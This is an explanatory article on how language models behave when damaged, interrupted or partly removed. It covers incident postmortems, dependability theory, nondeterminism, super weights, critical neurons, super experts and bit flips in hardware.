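# Whether an AI system that has been interrupted, damaged or partially removed behaves more unpredictably

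## What does it mean for a damaged AI system to be more unpredictable?

A learned system is a computer program whose behaviour comes mostly from numbers fitted to data, rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Large language models, which read and produce text, are the most familiar kind. A learned system can break, lose parts, receive new ones or stop before it has finished, and the people who run it want to know whether it then becomes harder to predict. Engineers have asked the same question about aircraft and power stations for decades, and much of their vocabulary applies here. But nobody designed the individual components of a language model, so there is no parts list that shows what a missing one used to do.

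Damage, in the narrow sense, leaves a part in place but makes it malfunction. On 25 August 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, deployed a bad configuration to some of its servers. According to *A postmortem of three recent issues*, the servers then occasionally gave a high probability to words that should almost never appear, and some people who asked questions in English got replies with Thai or Chinese characters in the middle.

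Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, switched off neurons (single computing units) in a model with 70 billion learned numbers and asked it for the capital of France. The model gave "Paris" a probability of 74% with one particular neuron off, 46% with two off and 0.0005% with three off.

Replacing one part of a system can expose faults in the parts that remain. In August 2025, Anthropic rewrote the code that selects each next word to fix a rounding problem, and removed an older workaround that no longer seemed necessary. The workaround had accidentally been masking a deeper bug. Without it, a shortcut for finding the most probable words sometimes returned completely wrong results, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

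Interruption means stopping a system before it finishes. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025) interrupted models that write out long reasoning before they answer. Some models put their unfinished reasoning into the answer, while others, under time pressure, stopped reasoning altogether and gave wrong answers.

In real incidents, an interruption can lead to a partial removal. In March 2026 Anthropic changed Claude Code, an agent (a language model that acts through tools over many steps), to delete its older reasoning once when a session resumed after more than an hour idle. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains that a bug repeated the deletion on every later turn. The agent kept working with less and less record of the reasons for its actions, and users complained of forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tool.

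### How a language model computes

A language model turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the products and applies a simple function to the sums. The weights are numbers set during training, and afterwards they stay the same for every input. The results of the arithmetic are called activations, and they change with the input. A neuron is one unit in a layer, and its output is a single activation. In most current models, each layer adds its result to the numbers it received instead of replacing them, so information can get past a layer that contributes nothing.

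A wrong weight can affect every later request, while a wrong activation affects only the request in progress. A bit flip (a binary digit changing from 0 to 1 or 1 to 0) can cause either error.

The last layer produces one score for each token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax, which *Words as Difference Makers* (2026) describes in some detail, turns the scores z into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

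T is the temperature. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the top few tokens, and at zero the software takes the highest-scoring one. Otherwise it draws a token at random according to the probabilities. It then appends the chosen token to the text and repeats the computation for the next one.

Each token becomes input for all the later ones, so if damage changes one word, the rest of the reply can change too. Softmax also gives a valid set of probabilities for any finite scores, even meaningless ones. The output step therefore can't detect earlier errors, and a badly damaged model will usually go on producing tokens as readily as an undamaged one.

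### Faults, errors and failures

"Something went wrong" can refer to a cause, an internal state or a visible result. Dependability theory, the part of engineering that deals with whether a system deserves trust, distinguishes the three. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gives the standard definitions. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the cause of the error. In the Thai characters case, the fault was the bad configuration, the error was a wrong probability inside the server, and the failure was the garbled reply.

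A fault may lie dormant until some input or condition activates it and produces an error, as happened with the bug behind Anthropic's workaround. An error may also disappear before it causes a failure, because the system overwrites it, never uses the affected part, or has enough redundancy to absorb it. In Qin and colleagues' experiment, turning off two neurons caused a large error, greatly lowering the probability of "Paris". But "Paris" still ranked first, so at temperature zero a user would have seen the right answer and there would have been no failure.

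Avižienis and colleagues also distinguish solid faults, which engineers can trigger at will, from elusive ones, which they cannot. Anthropic's word-selection bug was very elusive, because its behaviour changed depending on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were on.

The scheme's definition of a failure as a departure from correct service fits language models badly, because no document specifies correct service for a system that answers any question in any language. Hardware testers sometimes work around a missing specification by comparing the device with a reference copy, called a "golden unit". Research on damaged models mostly does the same, with the undamaged model as the reference. This is workable, but the undamaged model also makes mistakes, so some departures from it are improvements.

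Failures come in types, and the type largely decides how hard the failure is to live with.

- In a crash the system stops responding for good.
- In an omission some responses never arrive.
- In a wrong-value failure (Avižienis and colleagues say "content failure") a response arrives and its content is incorrect.
- In an arbitrary failure anything may happen. The worst variety is the Byzantine failure, in which different users see different symptoms and some see none. The name comes from an allegory about generals who must agree on a plan while some of them are unreliable.

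A crash is easy to detect because a program waiting for a reply can notice that none has come. Damaged language models tend to fail in ways that are harder to detect. In August 2025, a bug at Anthropic sent some requests to servers set up for much longer texts. At the worst hour it affected 16% of requests to one model, and a user whose request had gone to the wrong server was likely to have later requests sent there too. Some users therefore had repeated problems while others noticed nothing, and the reports that reached Anthropic contradicted one another.

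When an authorized person deliberately halts the service, Avižienis and colleagues call it a shutdown rather than a failure. An interruption becomes a failure only if it causes the system to deliver something wrong, such as half-finished reasoning presented as an answer.

### Four meanings of "unpredictable"

The simplest meaning is lower average performance. Someone who relied on a system to get 90 answers in 100 right may well call it unpredictable if it now gets 60, even if it reliably gets 60. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) use a measure of this sort in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They deliberately made the tools of 15 models fail with a probability of 20%, then divided each model's accuracy under these faults by its ordinary accuracy. Most models scored near the maximum, so their average accuracy fell little. The ratio does not show whether a model succeeded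 at the same tasks with and without the faults.

Spread is how much a system's behavior varies when it gets the same input repeatedly. Rabanser and colleagues run each task several times and score consistency as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of successful runs. The score is 1 if the model always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. In the experiment on the capital of France, if "Paris" counts as the whole answer and the sampling temperature is 1, the score is 0.23 with one neuron off, 0.01 with two and almost exactly 1 with three. Accuracy falls at every step, while the spread between success and failure grows and then almost disappears. Heavy damage can therefore make it easier to predict whether a system will fail than moderate damage does, though the wrong answers may still vary widely.

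A system is unpredictable in a third sense when its failures fall outside any list the operator could have drawn up. An operator may expect a cheaper version of a model to make a few more arithmetic mistakes and plan for that, but nobody at Anthropic seems to have planned for a model that produced Thai text. Avižienis and colleagues call a system fail-controlled if it fails only in ways that its specification lists, and to an acceptable extent. Unpredictability in this sense depends partly on the operator, since a failure is no longer a surprise once somebody has seen it, and Anthropic now tests for unexpected characters before it deploys a change. This makes it hard to measure, and most of the evidence about it consists of individual cases.

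Lastly, a damaged system can be unpredictable in the sense that its failures give no signal. Both of Anthropic's reports describe such failures. In 2025, its evaluations missed the degradation that users complained about, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The early complaints also looked like ordinary feedback. In 2026, the bug that deleted reasoning got past human and automated code review and several layers of tests, and engineers took over a week to find and confirm the cause.

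In principle, a model could signal a likely failure by stating its confidence. Rabanser and colleagues asked models to state their confidence after each task. In recent models, stated confidence matches the average success rate noticeably better than in earlier ones. It also distinguishes successes from failures better than before on a customer-service benchmark, but not on a harder benchmark for general assistants. These models were intact, and a fault that corrupts an answer could easily corrupt the stated confidence too.

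### What an average leaves out

Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, suffers some damage, and then answers 88 correctly. The natural reading is that two answers changed. The full record might look like this:

| | Damaged model right | Damaged model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged model right | 85 | 5 |
| Undamaged model wrong | 3 | 7 |

The damaged version got five questions wrong that the intact version got right, and three right that the intact version got wrong. So eight answers changed, but the number of correct answers fell by only two. More answers may have changed, because the damaged version may have given a different wrong answer to some of the seven questions that both versions got wrong.

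Most of the evidence on how damage changes a model's answers comes from compression, where engineers store the model's weights with fewer digits to save memory. This is a mild, deliberate form of damage. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) introduced a count of changed answers, or "flips". In most of its comparisons, accuracy moved by 2% or less, yet 5% or more of the answers could change, and in the worst case 13.6% did. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) reviewed 1,707 published comparisons between a compressed model and its original. The share of questions that changed between right and wrong was typically about five times the net change in accuracy. In 145 of the comparisons the two versions had the same score, but in 128 of those they differed on which questions they got right.

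For someone who depends on particular answers, the eight changed answers matter more than the two-point drop, which may be due to chance. If losses and gains were equally likely, eight changed answers would split at least as unevenly as five to three about 73% of the time, so the drop from 90 to 88 is no evidence that the model got worse. Nor is it evidence that the model stayed as good, because by Singh's formula it takes about 1,240 questions to show that two versions are within two points of each other when 8% of answers change.

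### How much an undamaged model varies

Eight changed answers after damage would prove little if the undamaged model also changed eight answers whenever the test was repeated. Sampling could cause such changes, because the software draws each token at random at any temperature above zero. Even setting the temperature to zero does not remove the variation.

In September 2025, the AI company Thinking Machines sent a large open model the same request, "Tell me about Richard Feynman", 1,000 times at temperature zero. Its paper *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports 80 different responses, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token they split, and 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" while 8 gave "New York City".

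This happens because computers round numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order of an addition can affect the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. Thinking Machines showed that the order varies mainly because servers handle requests in batches of different sizes, and the usual routines add numbers in a different order for each size. The size of a batch depends on how many other people are using the service at that moment. Many people had instead blamed the processors, whose parallel units finish in no fixed order. After the company substituted routines with a fixed order, all 1,000 texts were identical, but a separate test job slowed from 26 seconds to 42.

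These tiny differences affect some token choices more than others. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) compared token probabilities across processors and batch sizes, and found that the variation is significant for probabilities between about 0.2 and 0.8 and negligible near 0 or 1. A model's output is therefore less stable when two continuations are almost equally likely than when one is clearly favored. Mild damage probably affects these close choices first too, which would make it hard to distinguish from rounding in any single reply.

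Baseline variation also grows with the length of the task. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* shows how small rounding differences in early tokens lead reasoning models to different chains of thought and sometimes different answers. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) divides models' mistakes into a systematic part, which recurs on every run, and a part that varies between runs. The varying part is larger on questions where models reason longest and take the most actions. Interruptions are also most likely during long reasoning and long agent tasks, so experiments on interruption have the noisiest baseline.

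A careful study of damage therefore measures the undamaged model more than once. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), a study of how far a small decision-making model can be compressed, reruns the uncompressed version with different batch sizes and question orders and counts the flips. It calls this count the noise floor, and only flips above it can count against the compression. Fixed-order routines are a stricter alternative because they eliminate this part of the noise floor.

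The scoring method must also stay the same. Singh rescored the same answers from one unmodified model to a set of mathematics problems, changing only the rule for extracting the final answer from the text. The score rose from 23.2% to 56.6%, a bigger shift than any that compression caused in the same study.

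## Does a neural network lose ability gradually or all at once when parts are removed?

Both happen. A large network can usually lose some randomly chosen parts with little visible effect, but many networks also contain a handful of parts whose loss ruins them. Since the 1980s, researchers have commonly cited graceful degradation, a loss of performance roughly in proportion to the damage, as an advantage of neural networks. Most of the evidence for sudden collapse in language models dates from 2024 or later.

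### The case for gradual loss

In the 1980s, researchers known as connectionists built networks that represented each word or fact as a pattern of activity across many units, rather than with a single unit. Each unit took part in the patterns for many words. This is called a distributed representation. If one unit stops working, the patterns it took part in are slightly distorted, but none of them is lost.

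Suppose a network has 100 units that each supply 1% of its output. Removing one reduces the output by 1%, and removing ten reduces it by 10%. Now suppose that in a second network, one unit supplies half of the output and the other 99 supply equal parts of the rest. Removing the large unit halves the output, and removing any other unit reduces it by about 0.5%. The average reduction from removing one random unit is 1% in both networks. An engineer who removed a few random units from each would probably conclude that the second was sturdier, because nearly every removal would reduce its output by only half as much.

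El Mhamdi and Guerraoui (2017), in *When Neurons Fail*, proved how many lost units a network can tolerate. In their simplest case, one layer of neurons each outputs a number between 0 and 1, and the network's answer is a weighted sum of these numbers. The intact network is never off by more than ε′, and its user can accept being off by ε. If w is the largest weight in the sum, the network can lose any N neurons as long as

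N ≤ (ε − ε′) / w

If a network has 0.03 of accuracy to spare and its largest weight is 0.01, the proof guarantees that it can lose any three neurons and remain accurate enough, but if its largest weight is 0.5, the proof doesn't guarantee that it can lose even one. This tolerance comes entirely from having more neurons than the task requires, since a network with the minimum number has no accuracy to spare. The proof assumes the worst case, in which the neurons with the largest weights are removed and the input is one where those neurons matter most.

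For deep networks, the worst-case bound becomes too large to be useful. Each later layer can multiply a deviation by its number of neurons times its largest weight. With 1,000 neurons and a largest weight of 0.1, that is a factor of 100 per layer, or 10²⁰ after ten layers. In practice, most deviations partly cancel, so *The Probabilistic Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks in The Continuous Limit* (El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2019) bounds the effect of small random losses. The proof treats neighbouring neurons in a layer as similar. This is a reasonable way to model redundancy, but it leaves out any neuron that has no near-equivalent.

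These guarantees apply to neurons that go silent. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui show that no network can tolerate even one faulty neuron if that neuron can send a number of any size. This matters for bit flips because a flip can turn a small number into an enormous one.

### What a damaged reading network got wrong

Hinton and Shallice (1991), in *Lesioning an 'attractor' network*, damaged a network that had learned to turn the spelling of a word into a list of features describing its meaning. The network fed its output back into itself until the output stopped changing. Each word had its own stable pattern, called an attractor, which the network reached from any nearby starting point. Damage changed which starting points led to which attractor, so the network settled into the wrong one for some words.

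The damaged network made odd mistakes, but they followed a pattern. It often produced the meaning of a word that resembled the right one in sense, spelling or both. Patients with deep dyslexia, a reading disorder that follows brain damage, make the same mixture of mistakes. Plaut and Shallice's *Deep Dyslexia* (1993) gives the example of reading RIVER as "ocean". After severe damage, the network could sometimes still identify a word's category when it could no longer identify the word itself.

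This loss is gradual only across many words, because any one word comes out either right or as a different word. The type of mistake was fairly predictable, though. Hinton and Shallice found the same pattern of errors after damage to almost any part of the network, and *Attractor dynamics in word recognition* reports that pattern in an intact network of this kind when its input is degraded. Damage to this small network therefore seems to have made the kinds of error it was already prone to more common, without adding new ones.

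### Pruning

Engineers also delete parts of networks on purpose to make them smaller and faster, which is called pruning. In *Optimal Brain Damage*, LeCun, Denker and Solla (1990) estimated how much setting each weight to zero individually would raise a network's training loss. Their estimate is ½hw², where w is the weight and h measures how sharply the loss curves as the weight changes. They then deleted the weights with the lowest estimates. By this measure, a large weight can matter less than a modest one if its h is small enough.

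Later methods simplified the estimate. *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* multiplies the size of each weight by the size of the activations that reach it and deletes the weights with the smallest products. This works much better than using weight size alone, and the pruned model needs no retraining.

Pruned models can lose many weights before their performance drops sharply. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) summarizes earlier work by Jaiswal and others in which pretrained models could lose 30–50% of their weights without retraining, but performance collapsed beyond a sharp threshold. This tolerance is good evidence of redundancy but weak evidence about accidental damage, which, unlike pruning, doesn't start with the least important weights. Average performance can also stay steady while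 particular answers change, as happens with other kinds of compression.

### How later layers make up for a missing one

Language models also compensate for missing parts while they run. Each layer of a typical model has an attention part, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. Both add their results to a running sum that passes through the layers.

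McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied a model with 7 billion weights on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played. They ablated, or switched off, one attention or feed-forward part at a time by replacing its output with the output it gave on an unrelated prompt. They then compared how much the part itself had been adding to the score of the model's preferred answer with how far that score fell without it.

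Removing a layer lowered the answer's score by less than the layer's own contribution in most cases, although the fall should have been at least that large because later layers also lose an input. When attention layer 18 was removed, for example, attention layer 20 added much more than usual to the right answer's score. Some late feed-forward layers that normally push the leading answer's score down also did so less. For layers at middle depth, these two responses together restored about 70% of the loss, so removing a layer that had added 1 point to the answer's score would lower the score by about 0.3 points.

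The effect is named after the Hydra, the monster that grew new heads when one was cut off. It doesn't protect the whole network. Removing early layers had large effects even though they add almost nothing directly to the score, because all the later layers depend on them.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied smaller parts, individual attention heads, in several model families on ordinary text. They measured self-repair as the change in the correct token's score minus the change in the head's own contribution. If a head adds 0.5 to the score and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

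"Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models" found self-repair for many of the later attention heads. When one was removed, the parts of the model after it made up for some of the loss, but the amount varied widely, even for the same head. On some tokens they made up for almost none of the loss, and on others for more than all of it, so that the model did better without the head. Self-repair therefore keeps average performance up but makes it harder to predict how removing a given head will affect a given sentence.

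Some of the repair comes from a scaling step rather than from any change in how the later layers behave. Before a model computes its final scores, it divides the running sum by a measure of the sum's size. Removing a head usually shrinks the sum, so the division leaves the other parts of the sum a little larger than they would have been. Rushing and Nanda think this step may account for about 30% of the repair.

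It's puzzling that training produces any repair. Dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training, could explain it in some networks, but McGrath and colleagues found the effect in a model trained without dropout. They conjecture that training itself may occasionally break components.

In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) offer evidence for another explanation. In five of the seven model families they examined, each layer partly cancels what the previous layer wrote, even when nothing is damaged. They measured this with cosine similarity, which is 1 for two lists of numbers pointing the same way, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposites. Neighbouring layers averaged about −0.2, which means that if both write equally large numbers, the later one cancels about a fifth of what the earlier one wrote.

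The cancellation also grows and shrinks with the strength of the earlier layer's output, which Patrawala and colleagues confirmed by changing that output directly. Removing the earlier layer leaves the later one with less to cancel, so the net loss is about four-fifths of the missing layer's output. Part of self-repair may thus be a side effect of how these models normally work. Models learn this cancellation during training. In one model, it was absent 5% of the way through training and had appeared by 21%.

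### Deleting whole layers

The running sum also helps a network keep working when an entire layer is removed, because information can go around a layer as well as through it. Three layers give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 paths, and removing one layer leaves four of them intact.

McGrath and colleagues describe a study in which Veit and others (2016) deleted layers from image classifiers of this type. Veit's group found that most of the paths that matter are short and that layers often don't depend on one another. A path that uses 5 of 50 layers has a 90% chance of avoiding any particular layer, so deleting one layer leaves most short paths intact. Other researchers found that the layers of language models can be reordered without much harm, which Patrawala and colleagues list as a known example of self-repair.

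Middle layers are probably the safest to remove. Qin and colleagues suggest that these layers refine the result step by step and have redundant routes around them. Early layers have less redundancy, as the ablations in the 7-billion-weight model showed, and the most damaging single removals found so far are mostly in those layers.

### A single weight that matters

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* that setting one particular weight to zero ruins some models. The influence of this "super weight" comes from an unusually large activation that it produces early in the network.

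The feed-forward part of a layer expands each token's numbers into a longer list and then shrinks the list back with a matrix of weights called the down projection. Each number that comes out is a sum of many products:

yⱼ = Σₖ xₖ wⱼₖ

Normally no single product dominates. But if one input xₖ and its weight are both far larger than the rest, the whole sum roughly equals their product. The resulting activation is much larger than any other, and it is then added to the running sum. In the models Yu and colleagues examined, it stays there at the same size and in the same position through all the later layers, whatever the prompt. Those layers were trained with this huge constant present. Deleting the super weight cuts the constant by 75%, so every later layer receives input unlike any it was trained on.

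Yu and colleagues measured the damage with perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts text. Perplexity is exp(−average of ln p), where p is the probability the model gives to each token that actually comes next. A perplexity of 10 means the model predicts about as well as if it were guessing among ten equally likely tokens.

In the model Llama-7B, zeroing the super weight raised perplexity from 5.67 to 1,211. Average accuracy on seven tests fell from 70% to 35%, where guessing would give about 29%. Zeroing the 7,000 largest other weights instead, some of them larger than the super weight, raised perplexity only to 6.08 and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

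The damaged model shifts its probability to common function words and punctuation. After the prompt "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model gave "cold" a probability of 81.4%. Without the super weight, its most likely next word was "the", at 9.0%. In this case the wrong answer came with low confidence, which a monitor with access to the probabilities could detect.

When Yu and colleagues deleted the super weight but restored the huge activation, they recovered only about 42% of the lost accuracy. The weight also affects the other tokens in the text, which probably accounts for some of the remaining loss. Most of the models they examined had no more than three super weights, and none had more than six.

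### Three neurons in a billion

Qin and colleagues, who ran the experiment on the capital of France, searched 21 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion weights for small groups of neurons with a similar effect. In each model, they added random noise to the representation of a short text 100 times and recorded how much each neuron's activation changed. They then switched off more and more neurons, starting with those that had changed most, until perplexity on the text had risen at least tenfold.

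Three neurons were enough in six of the 21 models, including the smallest and the largest, so size gave no protection. The largest number needed was 45, in a model with 32 billion weights. Most of the critical neurons were in the down projection, where super weights are also found. The two phenomena probably overlap, although Qin and colleagues argue that they found something different.

According to the paper's abstract, the 72-billion-parameter model collapses, with perplexity rising by up to 20 orders of magnitude. The paper's results show that model's perplexity rising from 10.23 to about 22,400, a little over three orders of magnitude. The larger figure belongs to Gemma-7B, a model about a tenth the size, whose perplexity rose from 9.98 to 6.25 × 10²¹. Even so, the 72-billion-parameter model was useless afterwards, scoring zero on all seven benchmarks the researchers tried.

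The damaged Gemma was confidently wrong. A model that gave every token in its vocabulary the same probability would have a perplexity equal to the vocabulary's size, about 256,000 for Gemma. The damaged Gemma's perplexity of 10²¹ is possible only if it gave almost no probability to the right tokens, so its own probabilities would have been a poor warning of its errors.

The sharp threshold is clearest in a test on Llama-3.2-1B, which has four critical neurons. The researchers switched off every possible combination:

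| Critical neurons off | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| None | 17.9 |
| Any one | 18.1–18.5 |
| Any two | 19.0–19.7 |
| Any three | 22.7–24.9 |
| All four | 1,585,571 |

If the damage from turning off each of the four neurons alone added up, perplexity would be about 19.6 with all four off. Engineers commonly check whether a system survives any single fault, and this model would pass that check on these neurons. Even turning off three of the four gives only a mild warning of what happens when all four are off.

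Qin and colleagues also switched off up to 1,000 randomly chosen neurons in each of three models with at least 70 billion weights, averaging the results over ten trials. Perplexity rose gradually and only modestly. Switching off the neurons with the largest activations, or those with the steepest effect on perplexity by a standard estimate, didn't cause a collapse either. The neurons' location also mattered. In Llama-3.2-3B, switching off 1,000 highly ranked neurons from earlier steps of the feed-forward part seriously damaged the model, raising perplexity from 13 to 498, but switching off four neurons in a critical location raised it to about 387,000.

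### A partial replication

In July 2026 Subramanian and colleagues repeated the super-weight experiment on ten models. In five of them they zeroed the weights at the positions that Yu's group had published, and all five collapsed. Perplexity went from 13 to about 48,000 in OLMo-1B, and in two other models it became too large to compute. In the other five they zeroed the two largest weights in the down projections instead, and perplexity changed by less than 0.2% in every case.

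Subramanian and colleagues conclude that the collapse doesn't occur in all language models, but their null result could instead reflect how they chose the weights. A weight's size alone is a poor guide to its importance, as *Optimal Brain Damage* pointed out in 1990. In Llama-7B, for example, the 7,000 other large weights hardly mattered. Qin and colleagues tested 21 models, including one of the five unaffected ones, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. Switching off 11 neurons chosen by their method raised its perplexity from 12 to about 400. Two more of the five are base versions of models that collapsed in Qin and colleagues' study.

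That doesn't settle the matter, because switching off a neuron removes more than zeroing a weight does. These models may have critical neurons but no single critical weight. The obvious next test would be to search the models for activation spikes, as Yu's group did.

The replication also shows that a model can collapse without a large drop in its benchmark score. OLMo-7B's perplexity rose from under 10 to 42,000, yet its score on a set of four-choice science questions fell only from 73% to 61%. The test counted whichever of the four answers the model rated most likely as its choice, so the model never had to write anything. A damaged model can keep much of its ability to rank given answers after it has lost the ability to write one.

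### Are mixture-of-experts models sturdier?

Many recent models use a design called mixture of experts, in which a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, called experts. Such models are plausibly harder to break, since each expert handles only part of the work and training usually discourages the router from overusing a few of them. *Language models are getting harder to kill* (Wesel, 2025), a company blog post, reports some support for this. After candidate super weights were set to zero, all the mixture-of-experts models tested could still write coherent text, except one from the Qwen3 family.

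Removing whole experts has a different effect. Su, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, looked for the few experts that produce the huge activations in such models. They made the model skip these experts whenever the router chose them, and as a control they did the same with an equal number of random experts.

| Model and type of test | Super experts | Average score, intact | Without super experts | Without random experts | Perplexity, intact → without super experts |
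|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B, short answers | 1 of 256 | 67.8 | 49.4 | 67.8 | 3.84 → 6.23 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, short answers | 2 of 1,782 | 60.3 | 43.9 | 60.3 | 6.31 → 10.75 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, short answers | 3 of 6,144 | 70.2 | 55.0 | 70.4 | 8.70 → 59.86 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, long reasoning | 3 of 6,144 | 69.4 | 4.0 | 69.3 | 8.70 → 59.86 |
| DeepSeek-R1, long reasoning | 10 of 15,677 | 75.6 | 1.8 | 75.5 | 3.33 → 5.18 |

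These results are strong evidence against the idea that the design makes a model robust in general. At most, it may protect against the loss of single weights, and the evidence for that is a blog post whose search method could have missed some important weights. Wesel notes that large activation spikes remained after the candidate weights were removed, so the spikes may come from elsewhere.

The mechanism resembles that of a super weight. Each token divides its attention among the tokens up to that point, and the shares must add up to 1. When an attention head has little information to bring in from other tokens, most of its attention goes to the first token, where it does no harm. Researchers call this an attention sink. The super experts produce the huge activation that makes the first token work as a sink. Su and colleagues found that removing them from Qwen3-30B-A3B cut attention to the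 sink by about 90%. That attention then goes to other tokens at every later step.

Losing the same three experts lowered Qwen3-30B-A3B's score by about a fifth on short tests and nearly to zero on long reasoning. Whether the loss looks partial or total therefore depends on the test, probably in part because the answers differ in length. If each token has a 99.9% chance of being sound, 100 tokens in a row will all be sound about 90% of the time, but 10,000 almost never will. The damaged model typically repeated itself until it reached the maximum length.

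DeepSeek-R1 is the more worrying case because its perplexity hardly changed. With a perplexity of 5.18, the damaged model still predicted text better than the intact Qwen3-30B-A3B, although the comparison is rough because the two models divide text into tokens differently. In a perplexity test, the model predicts each token from the correct preceding text, so its mistakes never become its input. An operator who checked only perplexity might have approved a model that could no longer solve a single problem on three of the five reasoning tests.

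Experts can also be lost by accident, since operators often spread them over several processors. Suppose Mixtral runs on eight processors, each holding one of the eight experts in every layer. If one processor fails at random and the software continues without it, there is a 1 in 8 chance that the super expert is lost. The model would then still have seven experts in every layer, but not the one that sets up its attention.

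### Random and targeted loss

How a network fails therefore depends heavily on how its parts are removed. Qin and colleagues count about 1.1 billion neurons in the 72-billion-parameter model, three of them critical. A random draw of 1,000 neurons has about a 3 in a million chance of including any of the three, so the random trials were very unlikely to produce the collapse. The trials removed only about one neuron in a million. They show that typical neurons matter little individually, but they didn't test how the model would cope with losing a tenth of its neurons at random.

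Larger random losses are more likely to hit the critical parts, and the risk depends on how many parts must fail together. If a tenth of all neurons fail at random, a group of three has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of disappearing completely, while a single super weight has a 1 in 10 chance of disappearing if a tenth of the weights fail. A model that depends on a group of neurons is therefore less likely to fail from random damage than one that depends on a single weight, although someone who knows which parts are critical can break either.

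Changing critical weights can do as much harm as deleting them. Subramanian and colleagues retrained only the 4,096 weights in OLMo-1B that they ranked highest as super weights. Accuracy on the four-choice science questions fell from 61% to 26%, about what guessing would give. Retraining 4,096 random weights in the same layers instead raised accuracy from 61% to 64%, though they ran that control only once.

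Routine engineering can accidentally damage the critical parts. To store weights with fewer digits, engineers often cap the largest ones, because a few extreme weights would otherwise force coarse rounding on the rest. The capped weights are the kind that may be critical. Yu and colleagues found that a simple version of this procedure works much better if the super weight keeps its original value.

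"The Super Weight in Large Language Models" also lists the positions of the super weights in several widely used open models. A fault that zeroes one random weight in Llama-7B has about a 1 in 7 billion chance of hitting the super weight, but someone who has the list and can edit the model file can zero it deliberately by changing one number.

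## What do random hardware faults do to a running model?

Random hardware faults usually have no effect that a user would notice. When researchers flip a random bit in a running language model, most answers stay the same. A small share of flips ruin the answer or crash the program, and these seem to cause most of the damage.

### Where bit flips come from

A computer stores every weight and activation as bits. Cosmic radiation, electrical interference or low voltage can flip a bit without harming the chip. This is called a soft error, and the wrong value lasts only until the software overwrites it. Defective chips can also produce wrong bits. Meta (2024) lists manufacturing defects and ageing parts among the causes. Meta (2025) adds that a defective chip may give wrong results only for certain data, voltages or temperatures, and may pass its tests for months before failing one.

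Most data-centre processors use error-correcting memory, which stores a few check bits with each block of data. If one bit flips, the pattern of failed checks shows which one, and the hardware flips it back. If two bits in the same block flip, the usual checks detect the error but can't locate it. Three or more flips can go unnoticed, or cause the hardware to flip a bit that was right.

Error-correcting memory also doesn't correct arithmetic errors. If a processor multiplies two numbers wrongly, the memory stores and protects the wrong product. *ReaLM* (2025), a study of faults in language models, therefore assumes that memory is safe and examines only faults in calculation. That assumption doesn't hold everywhere, because outdated or low-powered hardware often has no error correction, as Chen, Tan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Bit-Flip Error Resilience in LLMs*.

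### Why the position of the bit matters

Many models store their weights in a format called float16, which has one bit for the sign s, five for an exponent E and ten for a fraction F:

value = (−1)ˢ × 2^(E − 15) × (1 + F / 1024)

For 0.5, E is 14 and F is 0, so the bits are 0 01110 0000000000. Flipping the last fraction bit changes F to 1 and the value to 0.5 × (1 + 1/1024), or about 0.5005. Flipping the top exponent bit instead changes E from 14 (01110) to 30 (11110) and the value to 2¹⁵, or 32,768.

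Bfloat16, another common format, has eight exponent bits and seven fraction bits. Its formula subtracts 127 from the exponent instead of 15. The same flip changes E from 126 to 254, so 0.5 becomes 2¹²⁷, about 1.7 × 10³⁸.

The top exponent bit is 0 in every number smaller than 2, and nearly all weights are smaller than 2, so flipping that bit almost always makes a weight larger. In float16, the flip multiplies most weights by 65,536, which turns a weight of 0.01 into about 655.

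Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, flipped bits at fixed positions in the float16 activations of Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, while it answered yes/no questions. Its accuracy fell from 84.0% without faults to 62.8% when they flipped the top exponent bit, but stayed above 80% when they flipped a bit at any other position. A random flip hits the top exponent bit one time in 16, so those hits alone would lower accuracy by an average of 1.3 points, a sixteenth of the 21-point loss. Random flips at the same stage also lowered accuracy by 1.3 points on average, so the top exponent bit could account for nearly all of that loss.

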